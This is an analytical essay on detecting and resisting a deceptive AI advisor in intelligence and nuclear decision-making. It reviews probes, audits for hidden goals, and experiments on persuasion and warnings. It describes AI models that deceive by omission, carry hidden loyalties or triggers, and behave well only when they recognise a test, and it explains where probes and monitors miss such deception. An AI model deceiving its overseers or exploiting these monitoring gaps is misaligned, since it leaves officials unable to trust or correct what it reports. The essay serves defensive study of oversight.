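People can also compare the advisor's summaries with original documents they have kept separately. Jones's talk gives a wartime example of an outsider checking an assessment against the underlying evidence. In December 1943 Britain asked the United States for help against the V-1, a German flying bomb. The American chiefs of staff suspected that the Germans had invented the threat to distract the Allies from the Normandy landings. They agreed to help if an expert of their choice could see all the details behind the British assessment. They sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton professor of applied mathematics, and Jones recalls that the evidence convinced him within an hour. The V-1 attacks on London began the following June.

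A person checking an AI advisor would need the freedom Robertson had to open whatever he liked. One reader could rate how firmly each original report states its claim, from 1 to 9, and another could rate the advisor's summary the same way without seeing the original. An honest advisor that softens every strong claim would lower the ratings of strong warnings and strong reassurances by similar amounts. If the warnings fall from 8 to 5 on average while the reassurances stay at 8, the summaries are skewed toward reassurance, which is the kind of pattern Jones advised looking for.

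### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany deceptive answers. A probe doesn't depend on the model to describe what it is doing, as reading the model's written reasoning does.

Early results were promising for larger models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Their accuracy was no better than chance in the smallest models, 70–80% in models with more than about 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and over 90% in versions trained to reason before answering. The paper also found that deception corresponded to many different patterns, from 20 in one model to nearly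 100 in others, so a probe that looks for only one could miss a lot of deception.

Many of the examples that researchers use come from models that were told to deceive, whereas a deceptive advisor would do so on its own initiative. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) was almost perfect at detecting deception that the model had been instructed to produce, but it barely worked on deception produced without an instruction. Its overall scores, which mixed the two kinds, were still high, with an AUC of 0.94 on one model and 0.98 on a larger one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

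A probe with a high AUC can also miss many deceptive runs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that were using tools under pressure. The best probe, which looked for false statements, had an AUC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to falsely flag 2% of neutral turns (a turn is a single step in an agent's work), it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

Suppose a service produces 1,000 briefings a month, of which ten are deceptive, and these rates apply to whole briefings:

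| False-alarm rate | Deceptive briefings caught | Honest briefings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7 | 20 | 22% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |

The stricter setting halves the false alarms but misses so many deceptions that a flag becomes less trustworthy. In practice, the results would probably be worse, because the false-alarm rates are for single turns and a briefing may take many turns. If each of 20 turns has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, an honest briefing has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

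The results are also weakest for deception by omission, which matters most here because an advisor can leave out the officer's remark without making any false statements. When *AgentDecept* combined detectors for false statements, concealment and evasive answers, they caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% setting, and most of the examples were still false statements.

In *AgentDecept*, researchers replayed runs from Google's Gemini, the model that had deceived, through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used a probe to read the smaller model's activations. This method is useful for a service that can reach its advisor only through the developer's servers. But the smaller model has no access to information that Gemini had and left out of the text, so the probe must have relied on signs in the transcript, which a well-written omission may not leave.

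*Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that is closer to a polygraph. The model is asked whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads its activations as it answers yes or no. The threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary text. The activations might reveal a lie even if the model denies it, but an advisor that has only left something out could truthfully answer no. A service would have to ask whether the briefing omitted anything that could change the reader's mind, and test whether the probe works with that question.

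Probes could be more useful for finding patterns across briefings than for judging single ones. If 10% of border briefings were deceptive, a probe set to flag 2% of honest briefings would flag about 15 out of 200, compared with 4 if all were honest. The service would first have to run the probe on border briefings written by people, because talk of armies and disguises might trigger it even without deception.

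### Auditing a model for hidden goals

An audit examines what a model tends to do in general, rather than whether a particular answer is deceptive. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models to test which auditing tools work. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the researchers trained the models not to confess when asked. One behaviour is a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is very close to what an intelligence service would fear in an advisor.

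An AI investigator then examined the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied questions for the model under investigation. This is encouraging for an intelligence service without access to a model's internals, because it can still ask varied questions.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents written for the purpose were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, and stronger training against confession made auditing harder. An intelligence service wouldn't know how its advisor had acquired a hidden goal, so it couldn't tell which success rate applied. All 56 models have something to hide, so testing them can't show how often an investigator would wrongly accuse an innocent model. The auditor study has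 the same limitation because all four of its companies were fraudulent.

### When a model recognises a test

All these tests are less reliable if the advisor can tell it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some evaluations Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. However, a model can also recognise a test and behave no differently.

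A model that doesn't recognise a test may also pass it, because the test never presents the situation in which the model would misbehave. CNAS describes models that Anthropic researchers trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. For an AI advisor, the trigger could be a real decision about war, which is also when a patient deceiver would act under Axelrod's model.

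Varied tests offer some protection. Suppose an advisor recognises 80% of tests, behaves well in those and deceives in the rest. If it recognises each test independently, there is an 89% chance that it will deceive in at least one of ten tests. If the ten tests are close copies, it may recognise all of them for the same reason, and the service would then learn little more than it would from one.

The service can also test the advisor on real work. It can save everything the advisor received and wrote during an actual crisis, then later give the same files to fresh copies of the advisor, changing one detail at a time. The original briefing is the most valuable part of the record because the advisor wrote it when a real decision depended on it. If most of the later briefings include the officer's remark and the original left it out, the service should ask what was different that day.

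## Whether warned users notice and resist misleading advice

A suspicious test result helps only if someone acts on it. Noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes, and in experiments people often do one without the other. An analyst warned about the border briefing might see nothing wrong with it. She might agree that it looks slanted but still write "annual exercise" because she has no other explanation. Or she might drop the conclusion without working out what was wrong.

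### Noticing and resisting

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) measured whether people notice and resist a chatbot's manipulation. They asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points the chatbot used a manipulative technique, such as flattery or a lopsided description of two hotels, and the researchers recorded whether the participant took its suggestion. Participants could flag any message that looked manipulative. A separate AI system monitored the conversation, and the researchers used it differently in each of five groups of 30, one of which got no help.

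| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. In the group without help, half chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. Yet four in five participants across the experiment flagged nothing. Someone who has just seen a warning has little reason to flag the same message, so flagging may understate what people noticed. But the groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been.

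People can also notice that an AI is steering them and still be influenced. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot steered people toward a particular book. About 61% of participants guessed that it was steering them, and nearly all of those knew in which direction, but the steering still worked on people who had guessed correctly.

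The warnings in *AI Watchdog* were often wrong. In the dismissable-warning group, the monitor missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised 4.1 alarms on the other 18 messages, so about two-thirds of its warnings matched the script. If only one message in a hundred were manipulative, fewer than 4% of warnings would be correct at the same error rates, and analysts would soon learn to dismiss them. The compliance figures also cover only the suggestions that came with manipulation, so they don't measure whether the warnings made people reject good advice as well.

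### What the warning reveals

Telling people that an AI wrote an argument does little to make it less persuasive. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Their support moved by nearly 10 percentage points whether the arguments were attributed to an AI system, attributed to a human expert or left unlabelled, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. Telling people about the AI's motive isn't always enough either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers were told in advance that a chatbot would promote some products, and those products were labelled "Sponsored". They still chose a promoted product 55.5% of the time, which was 5.7 percentage points less often than shoppers without the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

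Warnings about persuasion worked better on political opinions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each participant talked with a model instructed to change their view on housing policy or another political issue. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports, from a study of 1,500 participants, that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

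In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which way the model would argue. The combined warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. A general warning may therefore be about as effective for an intelligence service that suspects its advisor but doesn't know the advisor's goal, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

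Beliefs about facts may be harder to protect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which an AI system argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. They designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

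The model in that experiment was arguing for the truth, so it was good that its persuasiveness held up against warnings, but the same persistence would be a problem in an advisor that deceives by selecting true facts. Suppose the border briefing includes the fact that the army has held exercises every autumn for nine years. A warned analyst could check this, find it correct and trust the briefing more, even though it omits the officer's remark.

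### Annotating the manipulator's tactics

The largest protective effect comes from a much more detailed warning. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. After its third reply, 238 of the participants began to see a label on each manipulative reply. They could open the label to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden motive explained.

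Participants moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale without annotations, and 3.3 points with them. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for an interface change. The researchers had chosen beliefs that shifted easily in an earlier study and topics on which each participant was unsure, so people with firmer views would probably move less in either condition.

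The annotations also changed what people thought of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that it had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5. Willingness to act on its advice also fell, but by less than ratings of its ethics or intentions. The annotations limited how far participants' beliefs moved, but confidence in those beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

People rarely confronted the chatbot about its tactics, even when these were labelled. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from the annotated conversations. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% argued with the substance of the advice and under 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who went along more often tended to move further toward its objective, although they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

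The main obstacle to using this method is that the annotations came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, it wrote a plan that named its tactic and motive, and the interface displayed both. A deceptive advisor would be unlikely to give its users such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than expected by chance. The 12-point reduction therefore shows how people respond to nearly perfect warnings. An intelligence service would have to rely on probes or on the advisor's working text, and both can fail to reveal that the advisor left something out. Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment did not measure what happens when annotations wrongly label an honest one as manipulative.

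### Wrong answers with good explanations

Without a warning, people may judge an answer mostly by how well the advisor explains it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam questions, each with an AI system's answer and explanation. Ten answers were correct, and the other 30 were wrong but had explanations written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

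In about 65% of cases they said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, wrong answers got an average rating of 4.53 and correct ones 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it leaves out the cases in which people used their own knowledge. When they did, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and correct ones 5.76. The subject mattered too:

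| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

Participants did fairly well on politics and history, the subjects that sound closest to intelligence work, but they may already know the answer to an exam question about a past war. Predicting whether a foreign army will cross a border next month is more like a layperson answering a hard medical question, where they can only judge whether the explanation seems competent. On the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones.

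The most convincing explanations combined a neutral tone with citations, statistics or formal proofs. Flattery and emotional appeals usually did worse. Intelligence reports also use a neutral tone and many references, so a slanted one might not look unusual. Participants' average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

Fan and colleagues measured self-reported trust, not how people would have used the answers. They did not test warnings, and they caution that professionals may respond differently.

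### Open argument and hidden slant

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing opinions in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

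The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An intelligence service could impose a similar limit by accepting only short briefings from its advisor. The advisor could still do harm, since the coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points. A shorter briefing would also give the advisor an excuse to leave things out.

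Those were open attempts to persuade, which a deceptive advisor would probably avoid. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a hidden slant, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

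This is the best available evidence against the fear that slanted advice will gradually take over people's thinking. The shopping experiment also supports this conclusion. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, people chose promoted products 40.7% of the time, down from about 61%. A deceptive advisor may have to give up some persuasiveness to hide its intent.

However, the result may not apply to threat assessments. The chatbot could argue only when a user raised the policy, whereas an analyst on the border desk asks about the border every day. Velez and colleagues also argue that survey experiments exaggerate the political danger because a chatbot can't force users into a persuasive conversation, but an analyst has to read the briefing as part of the job.

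Opinions on economic policy also differ from beliefs about a distant army. A person's view on a tax depends partly on values, party and experience of paying it, and a chatbot is one influence among many. Someone can accept all its facts and still oppose the tax. An analyst has no comparable experience to draw on when judging whether a foreign general has cancelled leave. If the advisor's report is the analyst's only source for that fact, the analyst may have nothing to weigh against it.

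The chatbot was also trying to change people's minds, which a deceiver may not need to do. If an analyst expects a military exercise from the start and still expects one on the eve of the invasion, the deception has succeeded, but an experiment that measures changes of opinion would record no effect. Velez and colleagues' result is therefore more reassuring about an advisor that tries to create a new fear than about one that tries to preserve a false sense of safety.

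An advisor used daily could also keep renewing its influence as the effect of each conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's persuasive effect remained a month later.

### Whether leaders would listen

A sceptic could accept these findings but doubt that they apply much to presidents and ministers. Leaders have usually spent decades among people who wanted to use them. They rely on a few colleagues they have known for years, hear from rival departments and discuss important decisions face to face. They also have far more reason to be careful than an online volunteer planning an imaginary trip. The clearest case is the use of nuclear weapons, which it is hard to imagine a leader ordering on a machine's advice alone. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision.

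Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the sceptic some support. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects that turning this ability into real influence will be hard. A hidden slant that worked would be hard to observe, so not seeing one is weaker evidence than not seeing successful open campaigns. Still, the sceptic is probably right that a deceptive advisor could not simply talk a leader into a war.

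A deceptive AI advisor might not need to talk to the leader. Suppose its summary reaches a desk officer, who uses it in a paper for the head of the department, who tells the minister over lunch that the army is only conducting exercises. The minister trusts the head of the department, with good reason, and never learns that an AI chose the evidence. Neither official has lied or been careless by ordinary standards. Human control over a nuclear decision doesn't prevent this, because it governs only who gives the order, not who prepared the warning that led to it.

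The change of messenger can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a minister thinks an attack has a 10% chance and would give an AI advisor's warning a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the minister's estimate to 18%. If the same warning comes from a trusted colleague, the minister might give it a ratio of 8, which would raise the estimate to 47%. If the colleague has only repeated the AI advisor's conclusion, the estimate should still be 18%.

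Human staff offer some protection, because they can catch an error if they know something that didn't come from the advisor. The desk officer may remember that leave is never cancelled for exercises, and the head of the department may ask an awkward question. But a warning on the desk officer's screen has to pass through the same staff to reach the leader, and it can be dropped at any step, as the CIA's doubts about its Soviet agents were. The leader's own distrust is a poor substitute, because the leader still won't know what is missing and, as Heuer warned, may distrust the true reports.

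Very few studies seem to have tested the people who matter most here: military officers, intelligence analysts and senior officials. None of the experiments on warnings, explanations and persuasion described above used them as the targets of a deceptive advisor, and none followed a slanted claim from an advisor through trusted staff to a decision-maker. These professionals might do better than the people tested because they know the subject and can ask colleagues, or worse because they are busy and used to relying on the system.

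An intelligence service could test whether warnings help by giving its own analysts fictional cases, some with an honest advisor and some with a slanted one. Including both would let it count false alarms as well as successful deceptions. If a warning cut acceptance of a slanted conclusion from 60% to 40%, the service would need about 97 warned and 97 unwarned analysts, each judging one case, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The British experiment on ACH had 50 analysts in total.

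## Combining the methods when time is short

Every method against a deceptive advisor works only partly. Warnings, for example, make some analysts more careful but have no effect on others. An intelligence service would therefore use several methods at once, so that one might catch deception that another misses. This helps less if the methods fail for the same reason, or if there isn't time to use them before a decision.

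### What layering gains

Suppose four checks each catch 30% of deceptions and fail independently. (The rates here and in the examples that follow are invented.) A deception gets past any one check 70% of the time and past all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so together the checks catch about 76%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends layered defences for AI, based on the "Swiss cheese" model from safety research. Every layer has holes, and serious failures happen when the holes line up. With an AI advisor, the holes could line up because every check uses material the advisor has passed on.

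Suppose there is a 60% chance that all four checks fail for this one shared reason. In the other 40% of cases, they would catch 76% of deceptions, so overall they would catch about 30%, no more than one independent check would.

More checks with the same weakness would barely help, because together they can never catch more than 40%. Even ten in total would catch only 39%. But adding one check that works from raw recordings to the original four would raise the total from 30% to 51%, even if the new check catches only 30% by itself. A service with money for one more check should therefore choose it more for the kind of evidence it uses than for its sophistication.

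### Two hundred slanted reports or one

An AI advisor can write reports for thousands of people, but each slanted report gives someone another chance to notice. If each slanted report independently has a 1% chance of exposing the advisor, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An advisor that slants a single report in a crisis has a 1% chance of being exposed.

Scale therefore works against an advisor that needs many reports to reach its goal, such as one trying to persuade a government over several years to buy more missiles. It offers little protection if the goal depends on a single decision about war and the advisor stays honest until then, as the patient player does in Axelrod's model.

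Even the 87% is optimistic. The chance of exposure reaches one half only after 69 reports, or about four months if the advisor writes 200 a year, and leaders would be reading slanted advice until then. The figure also depends on each report giving an independent chance of exposure. If there is a 60% chance that checkers can't see the slant in any of the reports, the 87% falls to 35%.

Speed matters most when the deception is a single report. Six analysts who each need half an hour to trace a claim to its source can trace 36 claims in three hours. An advisor that updates its briefing every ten minutes would produce 18 versions in that time, so the analysts might finish checking a claim after it has been dropped from the briefing. They could avoid this by checking one frozen version, but it would miss whatever happened in the meantime. Speed also helps the service, which can put the same question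 to 200 fresh copies of the advisor in minutes if it has prepared the files.

It isn't clear whether people in a hurry would check an AI's advice at all. The Federation of American Scientists expects cross-checking to decline as AI shortens the time for decisions. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop that suggests otherwise. Technology and regional experts were given a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. They immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow a decision down, at the risk of losing the initiative.

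The participants were experts using an unfamiliar system in an exercise about AI, so they had good reason to question it. Officials who have used the same advisor for two years might not question it. The danger of everyone converging on the AI's view also came up at the workshop, and one participant compared the AI's presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

### Most alarms would be false

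A good check can still produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1% of assessments are deceptive, and a check catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 10,000 assessments, the results would be:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, or about 7%, are correct. If one assessment in a thousand were deceptive, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows how often AI advisors deceive, so a service couldn't tell how seriously to take an alarm even if it knew the check's exact error rates. The check is more useful for reassurance, since only about 0.2% of the assessments it passes are deceptive.

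Using more checks produces more false alarms. If a service runs four independent checks that each flag 10% of honest assessments, 34% of those assessments will trigger at least one check.

Suppose the advisor warns of an attack and a check flags the warning. If the advisor is honest, the chance of an attack is 60%. If it is deceptive, the warning is worthless and the chance is 1%. The table uses the error rates above to show what leaders should believe after one or more independent checks have all flagged the warning.

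| Checks that flagged the warning | Chance that the warning is deceptive | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No checks run | 1% | 59% |
| One | 7% | 56% |
| Two | 39% | 37% |
| Three | 84% | 11% |

A single flag should barely change a leader's view of an assessment. A leader who ignored every flagged assessment would discard 12 honest ones for each deceptive one, and some of the honest ones would be true warnings. Commanders made a similar mistake when they dismissed genuine war plans as planted by the enemy. A foreign government preparing an attack would gain from making an honest advisor look deceptive.

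Three flags are good reason to doubt a warning, but only 51% of deceptive warnings would get all three, and an 11% chance of an attack is still far too high to ignore. The service therefore can't rely only on deciding whether to believe the advisor. It also needs responses that make sense either way.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute IDA for the Pentagon, treats both kinds of mistake as serious. A president might use nuclear weapons because of a false warning or a misreading of the situation, or might doubt a correct assessment for too long and lose the chance to prevent further nuclear strikes.

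### When the decision takes minutes

Launch under attack leaves the least time to decide. It is the American option of firing land-based missiles after detecting an incoming strike but before the strike destroys them. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that. War on the Rocks reports that planners set aside five minutes for the launch itself, which leaves 25 of the 30 minutes for detecting the attack, assessing it, telling the president and deciding.

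Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of this time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, puts it at two or three minutes at best. The estimates are based on different times for the earlier steps, but under either one, nobody could trace a claim to its source. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

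Missile warning nevertheless has a good independent check because engineers built one in advance. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain that satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff and ground radars then track the missile. American procedure requires confirmation from two sources, such as infrared satellites and radar, that use different physical principles before officials treat the threat as real. Human analysts also interpret the data.

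Checking missile warnings against a second sensor has worked so far. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display a false attack. Chambers and colleagues report that officials identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons. But these false warnings were accidents, so no one was altering the second sensor's readings to match the first's.

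An AI advisor might be able to deceive leaders without tampering with the sensors. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he thought AI was almost certain to enter the surrounding systems, including intelligence systems, and warned that leaders might not know AI was shaping their understanding of events.

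That picture matters because analysts judge a missile warning partly by the international situation. Suppose the sensor readings are 1,000 times as probable in an attack as in a false alarm. If analysts start with a one-in-a-million chance of an attack, the readings raise it to 0.1%. If months of slanted briefings have convinced them the chance is one in a thousand, the same readings raise it to 50%. Real assessments are less mechanical, but the danger is the same. Analysts would have absorbed the slant long before the alarm, and nobody could remove it in ten minutes.

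### When it takes hours or weeks

Launch under attack is also the least likely of the emergencies that Chambers and colleagues consider. They think the United States is more likely to face a quick nuclear decision in a regional war, after an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon. Leaders might then feel pressure to respond within hours or a few days. They would need to know what the adversary had hoped to achieve and how it would react to a strike, neither of which sensors can detect.

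An AI advisor would have more influence here than in the missile case, because leaders would depend on summaries of intelligence about intentions, but time would still be too short for many of the checks. Some crises are slower. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to consider a nuclear decision, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) cites the four-day armed conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. In the border case, the third government might have the whole autumn.

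The times in the next table are rough estimates for a single disputed judgment, since services don't publish such figures.

| Method | Time needed | Minutes | Hours | Days or weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare sensors that bypass the advisor | Minutes, if already installed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run a probe on the briefing | Minutes, if already trained | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question fresh copies of the advisor | Up to an hour, with files prepared | No | Yes | Yes |
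| Read the originals behind the main claims | Several hours | No | Partly | Yes |
| Ask an ally how it knows | Hours to days | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Build an ACH matrix from raw material | Days | No | No | Yes |
| Commission a rival assessment | A week or more | No | No | Partly |
| Validate the advisor | Months | No | No | No |

Only the methods in the top two rows can be used within minutes. Agreement between two sensors is strong evidence that missiles are in the air, but a probe that detects nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a briefing is honest, especially if the advisor deceives by leaving things out.

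Analysts with only a few hours would have to choose which methods to use. In the border case, they might identify the two or three claims that the word "exercise" depends on and send someone to listen to the recordings about how long the troops will stay. A full matrix would take too long, but listing the rival explanations first takes only minutes.

### What a service can do beforehand

Many of these times assume that a service has already validated the advisor, trained the probe and installed separate channels. Shanahan warns that leaders in a crisis may be too rushed to ask what part AI played in the intelligence they receive, and wants governments to study the matter now. He would also make officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The disclosure would be more useful if it marked each claim that nobody had checked independently of the advisor,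 because a leader could read that in seconds.

Analysts can also record what an adversary normally does. During the Cold War, American staff tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day so they could recognise departures from it. Chambers and colleagues say this work has since declined. If people kept such a record of the army on the border without the advisor's help, they could consult it instead of the advisor to learn whether the army usually cancels leave in autumn.

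For nuclear crises, Chambers and colleagues propose a handbook that sets out in advance what leaders would need to know and how they would consult each other. They also want the president's main advisors to practise in exercises. Chivvis and Kavanagh similarly argue that prior experience with an AI system could decide whether the system helps or harms. But it is difficult to get busy officials to attend exercises, and those who have taken part in one may rely on it too heavily when the real crisis looks different.

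At least one exercise should remove the advisor halfway through. The Federation of American Scientists calls for tested fallback procedures and warns that people may lose the skills for tasks they hand over to AI. If analysts can no longer produce a threat assessment by themselves, then after a suspicious result they must choose between a briefing they distrust and no briefing. Keeping those skills means paying people to do work the advisor does faster.

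### Waiting

Some responses limit the damage from a deceptive advisor even if nobody detects the deception. Waiting is the simplest, and it may carry the least risk in the emergency that leaves the least time for checking, a warning of nuclear attack. The president can always choose not to launch. American missile submarines at sea would very probably survive a first strike, so a president who waited to see whether the warning was true could still retaliate. Chambers and colleagues note that the United States has arranged its forces so that it does not have to rely on launching on warning.

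The main loss would be the land-based missiles, which can't move out of the way. If the strike were also aimed at the leadership, the president might die before giving an order, and the Carnegie Endowment says getting one from a successor would be very difficult. Even so, starting a nuclear war over a false alarm is much worse than losing missiles in their silos.

Making delay compulsory is more controversial. Some analysts want governments to de-alert their weapons, which means physically changing them so that nobody could launch them immediately. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, surveys this dispute and the deterrence argument against de-alerting. An official US review in 2010 rejected de-alerting land-based missiles because an adversary might attack before the United States had finished making them ready again. Chambers and colleagues agree, and add that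 an adversary would probably hesitate to attack a president who could respond within minutes. A president who is willing to wait can get most of the benefit of compulsory delay and still keep the option to launch immediately.

In a conventional crisis, delay can do more harm. If the third government waits two days before moving troops to help its neighbour, the invading army may already hold the bridges. Waiting also protects only against a false alarm. If the advisor is hiding an invasion, every day the government does nothing helps the advisor.

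### Steps a government can take back

A government unsure whether to believe a warning can take reversible steps that help if the attack is real. It could disperse aircraft from a few large bases, send more submarines to sea or call up reservists. In the border case, it could move ammunition and fuel closer to the neighbour while keeping its combat troops at home.

These steps are harder to reverse than they look. The government across the border may see them as preparation for an attack and take similar steps in response, and it may also be relying on an AI advisor to interpret them. The Federation of American Scientists describes how leaders who act on the principle of "better safe than sorry" can make escalation more likely, and how the political damage from backing down keeps them on a mistaken course. An advisor aiming to raise tension would achieve that with an alert, even if leaders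 refused to go further.

Giving each step an end date would help. An alert might expire after 72 hours unless officials renewed it on the basis of new evidence from outside the advisor. The adversary might wait for the alert to end. But without an end date, whoever wants to stand down has to justify it, and a deceptive advisor can keep supplying reasons not to.

### Asking the other side

Leaders can also contact the adversary directly. This is useful even if the adversary might lie, because some misunderstandings serve neither side. In the Taiwan exercise, the experts had intelligence that China had handed decisions to an AI system, and they became unsure whether a machine or a person was behind its moves. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that leaders would tend to treat an aggressive move as intentional even if a malfunction had caused it. By calling, leaders could at least ask someone who might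 know whether the move was intended.

A call helps only if the other government answers, however. War on the Rocks reports that after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused President Clinton's call for several days. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the foreign ministry in Beijing took 12 hours to respond. China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes his ministry as saying that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". These cases all involve the same two countries, but they show that a government can't count on an answer within hours.

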